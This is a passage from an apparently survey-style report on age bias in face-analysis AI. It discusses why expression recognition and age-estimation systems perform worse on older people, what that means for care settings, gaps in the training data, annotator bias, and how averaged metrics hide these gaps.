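In *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021) argue that older people's expressions are harder to read mainly because of their facial muscles rather than their wrinkles. They selected photographs of 20 young and 20 older people from FACES and used the phone app FaceApp to make the young people look old and the older people look young. An aged young face should combine wrinkles with youthful muscles, while a rejuvenated older face should combine smoother skin with older muscles. The researchers showed all the pictures to 28 students, who judged whether each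 face was neutral, angry, afraid, disgusted or sad.

| Picture | Reduction in the odds of a correct answer | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Young face | – | 86% |
| Young face made to look old | 16.2% | 84% |
| Older face | 50.9% | 76% |
| Older face made to look young | 74.8% | 64% |

The accuracies come from a simpler version of the researchers' analysis that does not adjust for the expression shown. Adding wrinkles to a young face made little difference, but real older faces were much harder to read. Grondhuis and colleagues conclude that muscles matter much more than wrinkles.

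In the last row, removing the wrinkles lowered accuracy by another 12 points. It should have made no difference if muscles were the whole explanation, and it should have helped if wrinkles were to blame. The app probably damaged the expressions, perhaps by smoothing away creases that were part of them. If so, it is hard to trust that it added realistic wrinkles to the young faces.

The best argument that wrinkles make older people's expressions harder to read comes from neutral faces. In *Through a glass darkly*, Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues (2015) asked 45 people to rate 36 neutral faces for seven emotions, on scales from 0 to 6. Older faces averaged 0.92 and young ones 0.77. The difference was larger for anger, at 1.28 against 0.85. CERT, an automatic system, also scored the older faces as less neutral. Freudenberg and colleagues point out that poor muscle control is an unlikely explanation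 when people aren't trying to move their faces.

*Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age* found that software measured stronger facial movements in older adults than in younger ones for neutral, angry and sad faces. For the neutral faces, at least, the software may have counted permanent creases as movement. Sagging muscles also affect how a face looks at rest. The review *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* lists them, along with wrinkles and folds, as likely influences on how people read older faces.

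Tanikawa, Takata and colleagues (2019) also provide some direct evidence on muscles. In *Functional decline in facial expression generation in older women*, they compared three-dimensional images of 100 younger and 30 older Japanese women, at rest and smiling. Their title indicates that they interpret the results as a decline in the ability to make expressions. Even so, all five of Wang's models recognised older people's smiles almost perfectly.

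Wang says that the new results contradict the wrinkle explanation. I expect this is true only for posed expressions, where the shape classifier lost accuracy even though its input included no skin. On resting faces, the AffectNet models made exactly the mistakes that wrinkles would be expected to cause. A final layer that had learned to treat creases as a sign of sadness would also make those mistakes, and a new layer could correct them even though the wrinkles were still there. The errors on posed and resting faces may have different causes.

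### The evidence comes from very few older people

Kim's, Wang's and Gaya-Morey's teams all tested their systems on older faces from the FACES database, and Grondhuis and colleagues also took their 20 older people from it. Its older group has only 57 people, all white. If their resting faces look unusually stern, all these studies will have exaggerated the problem.

Wang cites a 2025 systematic review that searched five databases for studies that used deep learning to recognize older people's expressions. It found only 31 from 2015 to September 2024, and only six of those examined whether age affected performance.

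*Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) did use other pictures to test two programs that detect individual facial movements, such as a lowered brow, instead of naming an emotion. Both programs did worse on older people. One of them, NISL2020, scored 0.600 for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.224 for people aged 55 to 64, on a measure where 1 is perfect. But its test included only 15 people aged 55 or over. Many of the older people also appeared in poor-quality videos of patients with shoulder pain, on which the program scored just 0.271 overall, so the videos may explain as much of the drop as age does.

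The people in FACES were also posing under studio lights, and nobody knows how large the gap is for spontaneous expressions. Accuracy in general is lower outside the studio. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised networks, multimodal models and the commercial program FaceReader. On average, the systems recognised about 72% of expressions in posed photographs but less than 30% in more natural recordings of actors. They also labelled too many expressions as happy and often misclassified negative emotions. The study did not compare age groups, but with errors like these, a system might report false distress in some older people and miss real distress in others.

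Developers first trained all of Wang's models to recognise faces using MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of celebrity photographs. Wang therefore can't rule out that this shared initial training causes or hides some of the gap.

### False signs of distress in care

Suppose a care home uses a camera to check a resident's expression 100 times a day, and the resident's face is at rest in 90 of those checks and sad or angry in 5. If the software made errors as often as the AffectNet models did, it would report sadness or anger in about 56 of the 90 checks when the face was at rest. Even if it caught all 5 real cases, more than 90% of its reports of sadness or anger would be false. For a young adult, it would produce at most about 7 false reports.

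Staff who believed these reports might give the resident unnecessary medication or supervision, while staff who had learned to ignore them might miss the 5 that were real. Taking more pictures might not help, because software that misreads someone's resting face as sad will probably do so every time. A system with the RAF-DB models' weaknesses would be more likely to overlook a frightened or angry resident.

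In *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022) report that expression software rated people with cognitive impairment as showing more negative emotion than others during a memory test, and they suggest using this difference for screening. The difference was largely independent of age, so misread wrinkles probably don't fully explain it. But a clinic that applied one cut-off to everyone could still flag too many healthy people in their eighties if the software rated their resting faces as sad.

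Care homes already use face analysis on a large scale, mostly to detect pain. The best-known example is PainChek, a phone app for people who can't reliably say whether they are in pain. *Pain in people with dementia* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CQC, England's care regulator, describes a company that introduced the app in all 23 of its homes. The company has since made more pain relief available, and its use of antipsychotic drugs has fallen by 10%. Nobody can tell how much of either change is due to the app without a comparison with similar homes, but the example shows that the app's readings can affect which drugs people receive.

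None of the studies of expression software tested PainChek, but there are reasons to expect it to do better. It looks for nine facial movements associated with pain instead of guessing an emotion, and these are only part of its 42-sign checklist. Staff record the other 33 signs, such as how the person moves, speaks and behaves, which provide a check that a camera reporting emotions from the face alone would lack. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* found that it was reliable and valid for patients with dementia.

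## How accurately do systems estimate older people's ages?

Most systems that estimate age from a face make larger errors on people over 60 than on young adults, and on average they underestimate older people's ages. Across two studies of 31 systems in total, estimates for people aged 60 to 79 were nearly six years too low on average. Human observers underestimated by about three years. Because each estimate can be checked against a date of birth, the gap between age groups is a difference in accuracy rather than a preference for one age group.

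### Absolute and signed error

Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors in years, ignoring their direction. The signed error is the average of the estimated age minus the real age, so a negative figure means that the system's estimates are too low on average. Suppose two programs each estimate the ages of four 75-year-olds.

| | Estimates | Mean absolute error | Signed error |
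|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 71, 79, 72, 78 | 3.5 years | 0 |
| Program B | 71, 71, 72, 72 | 3.5 years | −3.5 years |

An absolute error of 3.5 years would be a good result for either program, but program B underestimates everyone's age. If a hospital used the programs to estimate the average age of 1,000 older patients, program A's errors would largely cancel out, while program B's average would be too low.

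A signed error of zero can also mislead, because errors at different ages may cancel out. In a report for NIST, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024, updated until August 2025), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested an algorithm from the Czech Technical University on visa photographs of people of all ages. Its overall signed error was 0.01 years, but its average absolute error for 70-year-olds was 8.3 years. Signed error is therefore informative only when researchers calculate it separately for each age group.

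### Software against students

Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age*, compared age estimates from 21 systems with those of 30 students, whose average age was 23. The systems included products from Amazon and Microsoft as well as free websites and phone apps. The photographs showed 240 people aged 20 to 80, each once smiling and once with a neutral face. The researchers concluded that the software was less accurate than the students and showed the same biases more strongly.

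In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) then tested ten open models on the neutral photographs and compared their estimates with the same students' answers. The table covers neutral faces only and shows averages calculated from both studies' published results. Each cell gives the mean absolute error, then the signed error, in years.

| Who estimated | People aged 20–39 | People aged 40–59 | People aged 60–79 |
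|---|---|---|---|
| 30 students | 4.4 / +1.6 | 6.4 / −0.5 | 7.1 / −3.2 |
| 21 systems, 2020–2022 | 4.5 / +2.0 | 5.0 / −0.7 | 8.1 / −5.9 |
| 10 open models, 2026 study | 3.9 / +2.1 | 5.0 / −1.5 | 7.7 / −5.7 |

On neutral faces, the 21 systems were about as accurate overall as the students. The students' advantage in 2022 came from the smiling faces. A smile added 2.4 years to the systems' average estimate for a young adult but only 1.1 years to the students', probably because smiling creases the skin around the eyes. With older faces, though, the systems were less accurate than the students whether or not the person was smiling.

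The 21 systems did worst with older women. Averaged over both facial expressions, they underestimated the ages of women aged 60 to 80 by 7.2 years and those of men in the same age range by 5.7. The students underestimated the women's ages by 3.8 years and the men's by 2.7.

Ganel and colleagues list five of the older systems as never giving an age above 69, which means they would underestimate a 79-year-old's age by at least ten years. One of the five seems to be listed by mistake, since its average estimate for older women with neutral faces was 70.5. The general pattern held when the researchers excluded all five.

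Accuracy also varies widely between products. One website had an average error of 4.8 years on older people, well below the students' figure. Low estimates are common, but one phone app overestimated older people's ages by about 6 years.

### Are the newer models more accurate than people?

In the 2026 study, Ganel and colleagues argue that the usual absolute error mixes up consistent overestimation or underestimation with a lack of precision. They propose measuring precision separately, as the average distance between the individual estimates of a face's age and their mean. If observers guess 66, 68 and 70 for a 75-year-old, the mean is 68, so they underestimate the age by 7 years on average, and the new measure is about 1.3 years.

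On this measure, the models did better than the students for people in their twenties, forties, fifties and sixties, but worse for people in their seventies. The models also underestimated the ages of people in their forties and older more than the students did. This difference was largest for people in their seventies and narrowly missed statistical significance for people in their fifties.

The new measure helps separate the two problems, but it shows how closely observers agree, not how accurate they are. If all ten models estimated a 75-year-old's age as 60, their error on this measure would be zero. DEX, a model from 2015, underestimated older people's ages by 7.6 years, and MiVOLO v2, from 2024, by 1.4. MiVOLO v2 also has the smaller error on the ordinary measure (3.3 years against 7.7), but DEX has the smaller error on the new one (2.5 years against 4.5), apparently because its mistakes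 are closer to the average mistake of all ten models.

The same objection applies to another of the study's conclusions, that people's age estimates become more accurate for faces over about 60. The students' guesses agreed more closely for people in their seventies than for people in their sixties, and a second experiment with 142 other faces gave the same result. But the students' absolute errors kept rising with the age of the face. A reluctance to guess very high ages could make the guesses agree more closely without making them more accurate.

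Measured by absolute error, the ten models were more accurate than the students for people under 60 and slightly less accurate for people over 60. DeepFace accounts for much of the models' error on older faces. It underestimated their ages by 21 years on average, and its average absolute error was also 21 years, so it must have guessed too low for nearly every one. The other nine models averaged an absolute error of 6.3 years and a signed error of −4.0 years on older faces, so they were more accurate than the students but still had a stronger tendency to guess low.

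### Have the same systems improved?

The table suggests that systems improved little at estimating older people's ages between the two studies, but the studies tested different systems. Many in the first study were commercial, while the second tested only open models, more than half of which date from 2021 or earlier.

Aizic, Yam and Ganel made a fairer comparison in *Facial age estimation in AIs* by giving 12 systems the same faces in 2022 and 2025. Nine systems had smaller absolute errors in 2025. The tendency to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate older people's also shrank significantly. They describe the gains in accuracy as modest but consistent.

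By 2025, according to Aizic and colleagues, the software had smaller absolute errors than people, especially for middle-aged and older faces, although people's estimates were still less skewed toward too old or too young. This conflicts with the results for the ten open models, which were slightly worse than people on older faces. Companies may have improved their products faster than researchers have improved free models. The results for the 12 systems may also overstate the software's typical accuracy, because a system still running after three years is probably being maintained.

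### The pull towards the average

Some of this lean would appear even in a well-designed system. A face is a noisy sign of age: some 75-year-olds look 68 and others look 82. Suppose that how old someone looks equals their real age plus a random amount that averages zero. A system could start from the average age of the population and move some fraction of the way towards the age the person appears to be:

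estimate = average age + *k* × (apparent age − average age)

If *k* is 1, the system takes every face at its apparent age. If *k* is 0, it gives everyone the same estimate. Let *V* be the variance of people's real ages and *N* the variance of the random amount. The average squared error is then

(1 − *k*)² × *V* + *k*² × *N*

The first term is the error from pulling estimates towards the average, and the second is the error from relying on misleading faces. Their sum is smallest when *k* = *V* / (*V* + *N*), which is below 1 if faces are misleading at all.

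Suppose a population has an average age of 40 with a standard deviation of 16 years, and the age people appear to be differs from their real age by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 years. The best estimate starts at 40 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the age a person appears to be. That fraction is 16² / (16² + 8²) = 0.8. People who are 75 look 75 on average, so their average estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 35 = 68. For 20-year-olds, it is 40 − 0.8 × 20 = 24.

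Estimates for 75-year-olds are too low on average because a population like this one has more people just under 75 than just over it. Among those who look 75, younger people who look old for their age outnumber older people who look young. An estimate of 68 is right on average for people who look 75, but seven years too low for people who are 75.

The pull toward the average age makes the system more accurate overall but less accurate for older people. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 8 years to about 7.2. For a 40-year-old it falls to 6.4, while for a 75-year-old it rises to 9.5. A developer who trains a model to minimise squared error, as the designers of the Aadhaar age estimator did in the early rounds, accepts this trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

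### What the pull explains and what it doesn't

The formula fits the broad pattern well. Both people and software overestimate the ages of young adults, underestimate those of older adults and are close to correct on average for ages in between. Comparing the youngest and oldest groups in the table gives a fraction of about 0.83 for the software in both studies and 0.89 for the students.

If this explanation is right, a model trained mainly on older people should instead overestimate ages, because the average it has learned is higher. FaceAge, a medical model and one of the ten, was trained mostly on photographs of people aged 60 and over. It overestimated young adults' ages by 6.4 years, middle-aged people's by 5.2 and older people's by 1.3.

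The formula cannot explain why models trained on much the same photographs differ as much as they do, or why a system would never give an age above 69. It also cannot explain the pattern of absolute errors. The pull alone should make those errors smallest in middle age, but the students were more accurate with young adults than with middle-aged people, as Ganel and colleagues point out. A likely reason is that people age at different rates, so their faces become less reliable signs of age as they get older. The formula assumes that faces are equally reliable throughout life.

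Errors also differ between groups of the same age. In tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, a second algorithm from the Czech Technical University underestimated the ages of 52-year-old women born in East Asia by 8.0 years, but those of 52-year-old men born in Eastern Europe by only 0.9. A pull towards one average age would have affected both groups equally.

### Which ages do NIST's tests cover?

NIST runs the largest public test of age estimation, but designs it mainly around young people. In its first results, from 2014, the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on visa photographs from Mexico. By August 2025, the lowest error on the same photographs was 2.6 years.

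The main accuracy table in the 2025 update covers only people aged 18 to 24. Most of the other prominent results concern age limits, such as the "Challenge 25" rule, under which shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. The tables show how often people aged 14 to 20 would pass. The May 2026 results had much the same emphasis. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports on Challenge 25 and on online safety checks for ages 13 to 16, but gives no figures for older adults.

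Hanaoka and colleagues explain this focus by saying that age estimation would ideally work as well for the old as for the young, but that this matters less in practice because many applications concern people around one particular age. This fairly describes alcohol sales, but is less true of the uses of age estimation in medicine or pensions.

Their appendix has better evidence, which gives the absolute error for every year of age from 0 to 90 on the Mexican visa photographs. This table shows the errors, in years, for four of the algorithms.

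| Algorithm | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 | Age 80 | Age 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 001 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Cognitec 000 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Dermalog 001 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Czech Technical University 003 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |

The Idemia algorithm was almost as accurate for 80-year-olds as for 30-year-olds, so large errors on older faces are avoidable, at least in this population. All four algorithms were much less accurate for 90-year-olds. The Czech algorithm estimated age to within three years for almost none of the 670 photographs of 90-year-olds, which suggests that it rarely gives estimates close to 90.

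These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the algorithms tend to overestimate or underestimate age at 70 or 80, or by how much. The report gives signed errors by sex and region of birth for photographs from US immigration offices, but those tables stop at age 52, even though the collection includes people up to 98. Extending the tables would be the easiest way to fill the gap, because NIST already has the photographs.

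### When does an underestimate do harm?

Underestimating a 75-year-old's age won't stop them from buying wine. They would fail a Challenge 25 check only if the software's estimate were more than 50 years too low, and even DeepFace's average error would put them at 54.

Harm occurs when the age limit is high, as with the Aadhaar system's cut-off of 60 for pensions. If the average age is 40 and the fraction is 0.8, people have to be 65 before their average estimate reaches 60.

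The same problem affects counts of people by age. Hanaoka and colleagues list audience statistics and age-targeted advertising among the uses of age estimation. A library that used a camera to estimate its visitors' ages would probably count too few people over 60, and might plan too few services for them.

The report also suggests checking that a new passport photograph looks about ten years older than the previous one, to catch people who resubmit an old picture. But if an algorithm rarely estimates an age above 80, it may give nearly the same estimate for a person's photographs at 82 and 92, and the check could wrongly flag the new one as reused.

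Underestimation can even benefit people. AntiAgeist, a judge in Beauty.AI, compared perceived age with real age. If it underestimated ages as in the worked example, it would have estimated that a typical 85-year-old looked 9 years younger and a typical 62-year-old only about 4. That would have favoured the oldest entrants in the 60+ group for reasons unrelated to their looks.

### FaceAge and the patient's "biological" age

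FaceAge, which Bontempi and colleagues described in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, is meant to estimate biological age, meaning how far a person's body has declined, rather than chronological age, which doctors normally know already. According to Ganel and colleagues' 2026 paper, its estimates were a significant marker of longevity and disease in people with cancer. They also cite a study of identical twins that linked differences in how old the twins looked to biological signs of ageing, including mortality.

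When a doctor uses estimated age to judge health, a difference between the estimate and the patient's real age is not necessarily an error. A 75-year-old who looks 68 may be in better health than most people of that age. But in the worked example, 68 is the average estimate for all 75-year-olds, so a doctor who took it as a sign of slow ageing would be misreading an ordinary result. A 75-year-old with an estimate of 72 would look older than most people of that age, even though the estimate is three years below their real age. The doctor therefore needs to compare the estimate with those of other people the same age. Researchers who estimate age from brain scans have also found that older people's ages are underestimated, and have developed statistical corrections for this.

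FaceAge overestimated older people's ages by only 1.3 years on average in the 2026 comparison. It overestimates young adults' ages by more than 6 years on average, which would matter more, since a clinic that used it on healthy 30-year-olds could conclude that most of them were ageing prematurely.

The system's individual estimates also vary widely. The absolute error for people aged 60 to 79 was 5.8 years. The test compared the estimates only with people's ages, so it can't show how much of that error reflects real differences in health. If most of it is noise, an estimate of 80 for a 75-year-old is only weak evidence of poor health.

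Some of it is probably noise, judging by a test of other algorithms on photographs of one person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Even the steadiest algorithms had a standard deviation of about 2 years, which the researchers suspect came from changes in hair, clothing and lighting. The first six algorithms in the test also nearly always overestimated Kalina's age, often by around five years. A clinic could average several photographs to reduce the variation, but that would not correct a consistent error about one face. Kalina was no older than 43 in the pictures, and FaceAge was not among the algorithms.

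## Why do these disadvantages arise?

No single cause explains all of these disadvantages. A shortage of older faces in training data probably causes some of the errors in reading expressions and estimating ages, and average accuracy figures don't reveal those errors. Age preferences seem to come mainly from people's opinions, which models learn from labels and captions. Nobody has yet shown why recognition systems confuse older strangers with one another.

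### How few older faces are there?

Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, examined the documentation of 92 face datasets used in face recognition research. Only 24 mentioned age. Five definitely included people over 65, and only one, a collection of 616 Iranian faces, included anyone as old as 85. By comparison, about 13% of Americans were 65 or over in 2010.

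The shortage is less certain than "five out of 92" suggests, because Park and colleagues could establish a maximum age for only 12 of the datasets. Five out of 12 is the fairer figure. Many of the other 80 may contain some older people whose ages nobody recorded.

Counting images gives a better idea of the problem, and Chu's research group did this for *Examining the technology-mediated cycles of injustice that contribute to digital ageism*. The shares in the first four rows below come from the group's later review, *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning* (Chu, Donato-Woodger and colleagues, 2024).

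The last two rows come from newer counts of expression datasets. In *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026), Gao, Fu and colleagues found fewer than 100 older faces among the roughly 16,000 in RAF-DB. In *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025), Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues combined 24 datasets and found that 55% of the images showed people aged 20 to 40.

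| Dataset | Age group | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 61 and over | 0.7% |
| MORPH Longitudinal | 60 and over | 1.4% |
| CACD | Over 60 | 1.8% |
| APPA-REAL | 60 and over | 6% |
| RAF-DB | 65 and over | Under 0.7% |
| 24 expression datasets combined | Over 60 | 7% |

Even these shares overstate how well the datasets cover old age, because a category such as "60 and over" can include few or no very old people. According to Park and colleagues, the oldest person in CACD is 62, so everyone in its top group is between 60 and 62. The documentation for RAF-DB gives a maximum age of 70. In APPA-REAL, only 81 of the 7,591 images show anyone aged 80 or over.

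The counts for the expression datasets rely partly on age-estimation software, which tends to underestimate older people's ages. Gao and colleagues first tried the open model DeepFace, but its average error on UTKFace was 27 years for people in their seventies, so it would have counted a typical 75-year-old as middle-aged. They trained a more accurate estimator before counting, but it still slightly underestimates the ages of people over 50, so the true number of older people in RAF-DB may be a little higher.

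One reason for the shortage is convenience. Park and colleagues found that a quarter of the datasets with any information on age drew on university students. Newer datasets can have the same gap. In *POLAR* (2025), a set of portraits for modelling how light falls on faces, 51% of the people are aged 20 to 30 and nobody is over 55. *SynPAIN* (2025) points out that BP4D+, a dataset for detecting the facial movements involved in pain, includes nobody over 66, while the average age in long-term care is over 83.

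### Does the shortage cause the errors?

Park and colleagues did not test any software, so their counts cannot show how the shortage affects it. The best evidence that the ages in training data matter comes from age estimation. FaceAge, which was trained mostly on people aged 60 and over, slightly overestimates older people's ages, while most other models underestimate them.

Gao and colleagues' new estimator did much better than DeepFace on older people, with an average error below 10 years for every age group up to 89. They limited the training data to 200 photographs for each year of age so that young adults no longer dominated. But they also changed the network and the training method, and they tested the estimator on photographs from the same collection as the training data, so their results do not show that balancing the ages alone caused the improvement.

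Software that classifies people as men or women provides similar evidence. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, a model trained on the existing FairFace dataset correctly classified 57.9% of women aged 60 to 69. A model trained on a new dataset with a more even mix of ages, races and sexes correctly classified 63.2%. The gain was modest, and the second model still misclassified more than a third of these women.

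In expression recognition, the number of older faces in the training data does not predict the size of the error gap. AffectNet has about 284,000 training images. If just 1% of them showed people over 65, it would have 2,840 older faces, compared with fewer than 100 in RAF-DB. Yet in Wang's tests, models trained on each dataset lost about the same amount of accuracy on older people.

Wang suggests that each model's weakness corresponds to a gap in its training data. AffectNet has plenty of neutral faces, but models trained on it misread the neutral faces of older people. If the data is to blame, either it has too few older neutral faces or those faces are mislabeled. Wang retrained the final layer and found that the networks had learned enough to read older faces, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

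More pictures of older people won't help much if they are poor training material. The ElderReact dataset contains videos of only 46 older people reacting spontaneously. Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained two networks on still frames from ElderReact and tested them on other frames from it. The networks averaged 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and did worse on other datasets. The researchers attribute the low scores to the difficulty of reading spontaneous expressions from still images.

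For detection and recognition, a shortage of older faces in the training data is only a plausible explanation. NIST mentions it as a possible reason for differences in false matches, but none of the studies of these tasks retrained a system on more faces of older people to test this.

### How an average hides the gap

Suppose 5% of the images in a dataset show older people, and a model is right for 92% of the young faces and 78% of the older ones. Its overall accuracy is

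0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 78% = 91.3%

Closing the whole 14-point gap would raise overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 92%. The developers could achieve the same gain by raising accuracy on young faces from 92% to about 92.7%. In a test with 1,000 photographs, that gain would be seven more correct answers, which is well within the margin of error.

Closing a 14-point gap for older people on RAF-DB would add less than 0.1 points to the overall score, because there are fewer than 100 older faces among 16,000. A team trying to top the rankings would therefore gain almost nothing from it. If older people made up 5% of the test, the same improvement would add 0.7 points, which would look attractive because researchers compete over differences of this size. According to the figures Wang cites, QCS scored 92.5% on RAF-DB and POSTER++ scored 92.2%.

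Training has the same weakness, because it reduces the average loss over all the photographs. Every face counts equally, but few of the faces are older. In the example, older people account for about 13% of the errors (1.1 of every 8.7), so errors on young faces have the most influence on training.

Still, this does not force a model to do badly on older people. It can learn to read faces from both groups if the data contain enough examples, as Wang's retraining experiment showed. The average therefore better explains why gaps go unnoticed than why they appear.

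Developers cannot notice a gap between age groups without age labels. Gaya-Morey and colleagues, for example, had to add estimated ages to AffectNet before they could study age bias with it. Even researchers who set out to help older people have often used unsuitable tests. Chu and colleagues found that, of eight studies that tried to reduce age bias, seven tested their models on the same kind of skewed data they had used for training.

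Averages that hide differences between age groups can't fully explain these disadvantages. NIST published recognition results by age in 2019, so developers have known about the false matches for years, yet Grother's 2026 talk still showed a large gap in one algorithm.

### What annotators teach a model

Age preferences can come from the people who label the data. The First Impressions dataset contains 10,000 YouTube clips of about 15 seconds each, showing people talking to a camera. Annotators watched two clips at a time and chose, for example, which person seemed friendlier or more organised. The questions covered five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and which of the two people they would invite to a job interview.

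*Person Perception Biases Exposed* compared annotators' choices between pairs of people with how old those people looked. Between two men, annotators tended to favour the older-looking one on every measure except openness and extraversion. Between two women, they usually favoured the younger-looking one on every measure. A model trained on these labels would therefore favour older-looking men and younger-looking women.

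The finding has several limits. Software estimated the ages, with an average error of about seven years, and the analysis covered only pairs of white people of the same sex. "Older" meant older than the other person in the pair, who might have been 25. Few pairs had large age differences, so the results provide little evidence about people in their seventies.

Attractiveness may explain part of the preference for younger women. Annotators also favoured people whom a separate program scored as more attractive, and this effect was stronger in comparisons between women. The program was trained on ratings from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so its scores may have depended on youth. The study did not separate the effect of age from that of attractiveness.

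Converting annotators' pairwise choices into scores can make a bias larger. The dataset's creators used these choices to give each clip a score between 0 and 1, since most training methods need one label per example. In pairs of a man and a woman, annotators had judged the woman more open 53.6% of the time. After the conversion, the woman had the higher openness score in 59.6% of the same pairs.

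A likely reason is that each score combines many choices. If annotators prefer one person to another 54% of the time, a single choice is close to a coin toss. Over hundreds of comparisons, the random part cancels out, and the preferred person almost always ends up with the higher score. The study found that small preferences for sex and ethnicity were magnified in this way. The same probably happens with age, but the researchers did not check.

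These labels don't explain the results for today's multimodal models. First Impressions annotators thought older men more conscientious, whereas the models in StylisticBias judged elderly people less favourably on both competence and warmth. Perhaps most of the "older" men in the clips were middle-aged, and people judge someone who looks frail differently. First Impressions is better evidence that labels contain attitudes to age than of what those attitudes are in every setting.

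Labels could also cause an error gap if AffectNet's annotators mislabeled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. But the people who rated the FACES photographs misread such faces much less often than the AffectNet models did. Labels could explain the whole gap only if AffectNet's annotators were far less accurate than those raters, or if training amplified their mistakes. Having new annotators relabel older people's neutral faces in AffectNet would help settle the question.

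### From captions to multimodal models

Captions serve partly as labels for a multimodal model. The magazine Generations gives the example of a stock photograph captioned "older person walking". The person is using a wheeled walking frame, which the caption doesn't mention. The magazine adds that internet images often show older adults with walkers, canes or wheelchairs.

A model could learn a stereotype from captioned photographs even if none of the captions are unkind. If many photographs captioned "older person" include a walking frame that the text doesn't mention, "older" may be the word that best predicts the frame. An image generator might then add a walking frame when a user asks for an older person. A model that answers questions about images might associate an older face with dependence, even in a portrait that shows no walking frame.

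Flattering captions beside pictures of young adults could create an age preference in the same way. All of this is inference, because the studies described here measure the models' preferences but do not trace them to particular captions. Other stages of training could also create or strengthen a preference. A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same photographs, one with the original captions and one with captions that treat all ages alike, and then compare their judgements of older faces.

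### Has fairness research overlooked age?

Woemmel and Nielsen argue in *Ageism unrestrained?* that machine-learning researchers have become sensitive to fairness but continue to overlook older people. In a companion paper, *Invisible Inequities* (2024), Nielsen and Woemmel describe how research marginalises age as a protected category, both openly and by omission, and suggest that technical and legal factors contribute. Stypinska made a similar complaint in 2022.

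Good evidence supported this argument when it was made. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that papers about specific groups concentrated on race and gender, and warned that this focus could lead researchers to ignore other groups. Chu and colleagues screened 7,903 publications up to January 2022 and found only eight that tried to reduce bias against older people.

But age was never entirely missing. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists age, gender, race and skin tone among the characteristics that fairness studies typically examine. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) calls sex, race and age the three most commonly studied. Its own tests, on tables of personal data such as credit records, suggest that the three still don't get equal attention. Of its six tasks, three concern sex, two race and one age.

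Face-analysis researchers have also paid more attention to age since 2024. Gaya-Morey, Gao and Wang have all led studies devoted to age bias in expression software, and GRAS and StylisticBias test age alongside other characteristics. But researchers still neglect the oldest people, who are missing from GRAS and from NIST's main tables on age estimation.

Neglect can allow an existing error to persist. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, found that commercial software often misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women. According to Park and colleagues, the developers then retrained their systems on more balanced data and reduced the errors nearly tenfold on a similar test. The companies may have aimed their improvements at that kind of test, but the case suggests that public attention can lead to quick repairs. There has been no equally prominent case involving older people.

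### Why more older faces can leave a preference in place

Adding older faces to the training data can reduce errors if the faces are labelled correctly. A model trained on thousands of resting older faces labelled "neutral" can learn not to treat wrinkles as a sign of sadness.

Adding more faces labeled the same way does not remove an age preference, because the labels themselves contain it. In the invented example of youth as a proxy for beauty, annotators called only 20% of older faces attractive. Chance could easily move that figure up or down by 11 points in a dataset with 50 older faces, but by only about one point in a dataset with 5,000. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the same 20%, so a model trained on it may reproduce the annotators' preference more faithfully.

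Balancing a dataset by adding older faces would not stop a model from using youth as a proxy for beauty if labellers still rate younger faces as more beautiful. The result could change only if different people labelled the added faces, or if the developers stopped asking for a judgement that depends on age.

The table matches each proposed cause to the failures it could explain.

| Cause | Failures it could explain | Evidence | Would more older faces help? |
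|---|---|---|---|
| Few older faces in training data | Errors in reading expressions and estimating age; perhaps missed faces and false matches | Moderate for age estimates, mixed for expressions, weak for detection and recognition | Yes, if the labels are correct |
| Reliance on average accuracy | Error gaps that developers fail to notice or correct | Clear arithmetic, but little direct evidence about developers' choices | Yes, because older people would count for more in the average |
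| Pull towards the average age | Age estimates that are too low for older people | Strong for the general pattern | Yes, but too many could make estimates too high for the young |
| Physical changes in faces | Part of the gap in reading expressions; less precise age estimates | Good for posed expressions, disputed for resting faces | Partly |
| Annotators' opinions | Age preferences; perhaps false sadness and anger in resting faces | Good that labels contain them, weaker on how far they explain current models | No, if the new labels contain the same opinions |
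| Youth as a proxy for beauty | Lower attractiveness scores for older faces | Moderate for classifiers trained on CelebA | No, while the labels reward youth |
| Attitudes in captions | Age preferences in multimodal models; stereotyped images | Inference | Not without different captions |
| Neglect by researchers | Missing tests and slow repairs, especially for the oldest people | Good up to 2024, weaker for face analysis since | Only if researchers also test on them |

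## How can fairness to older people be measured?

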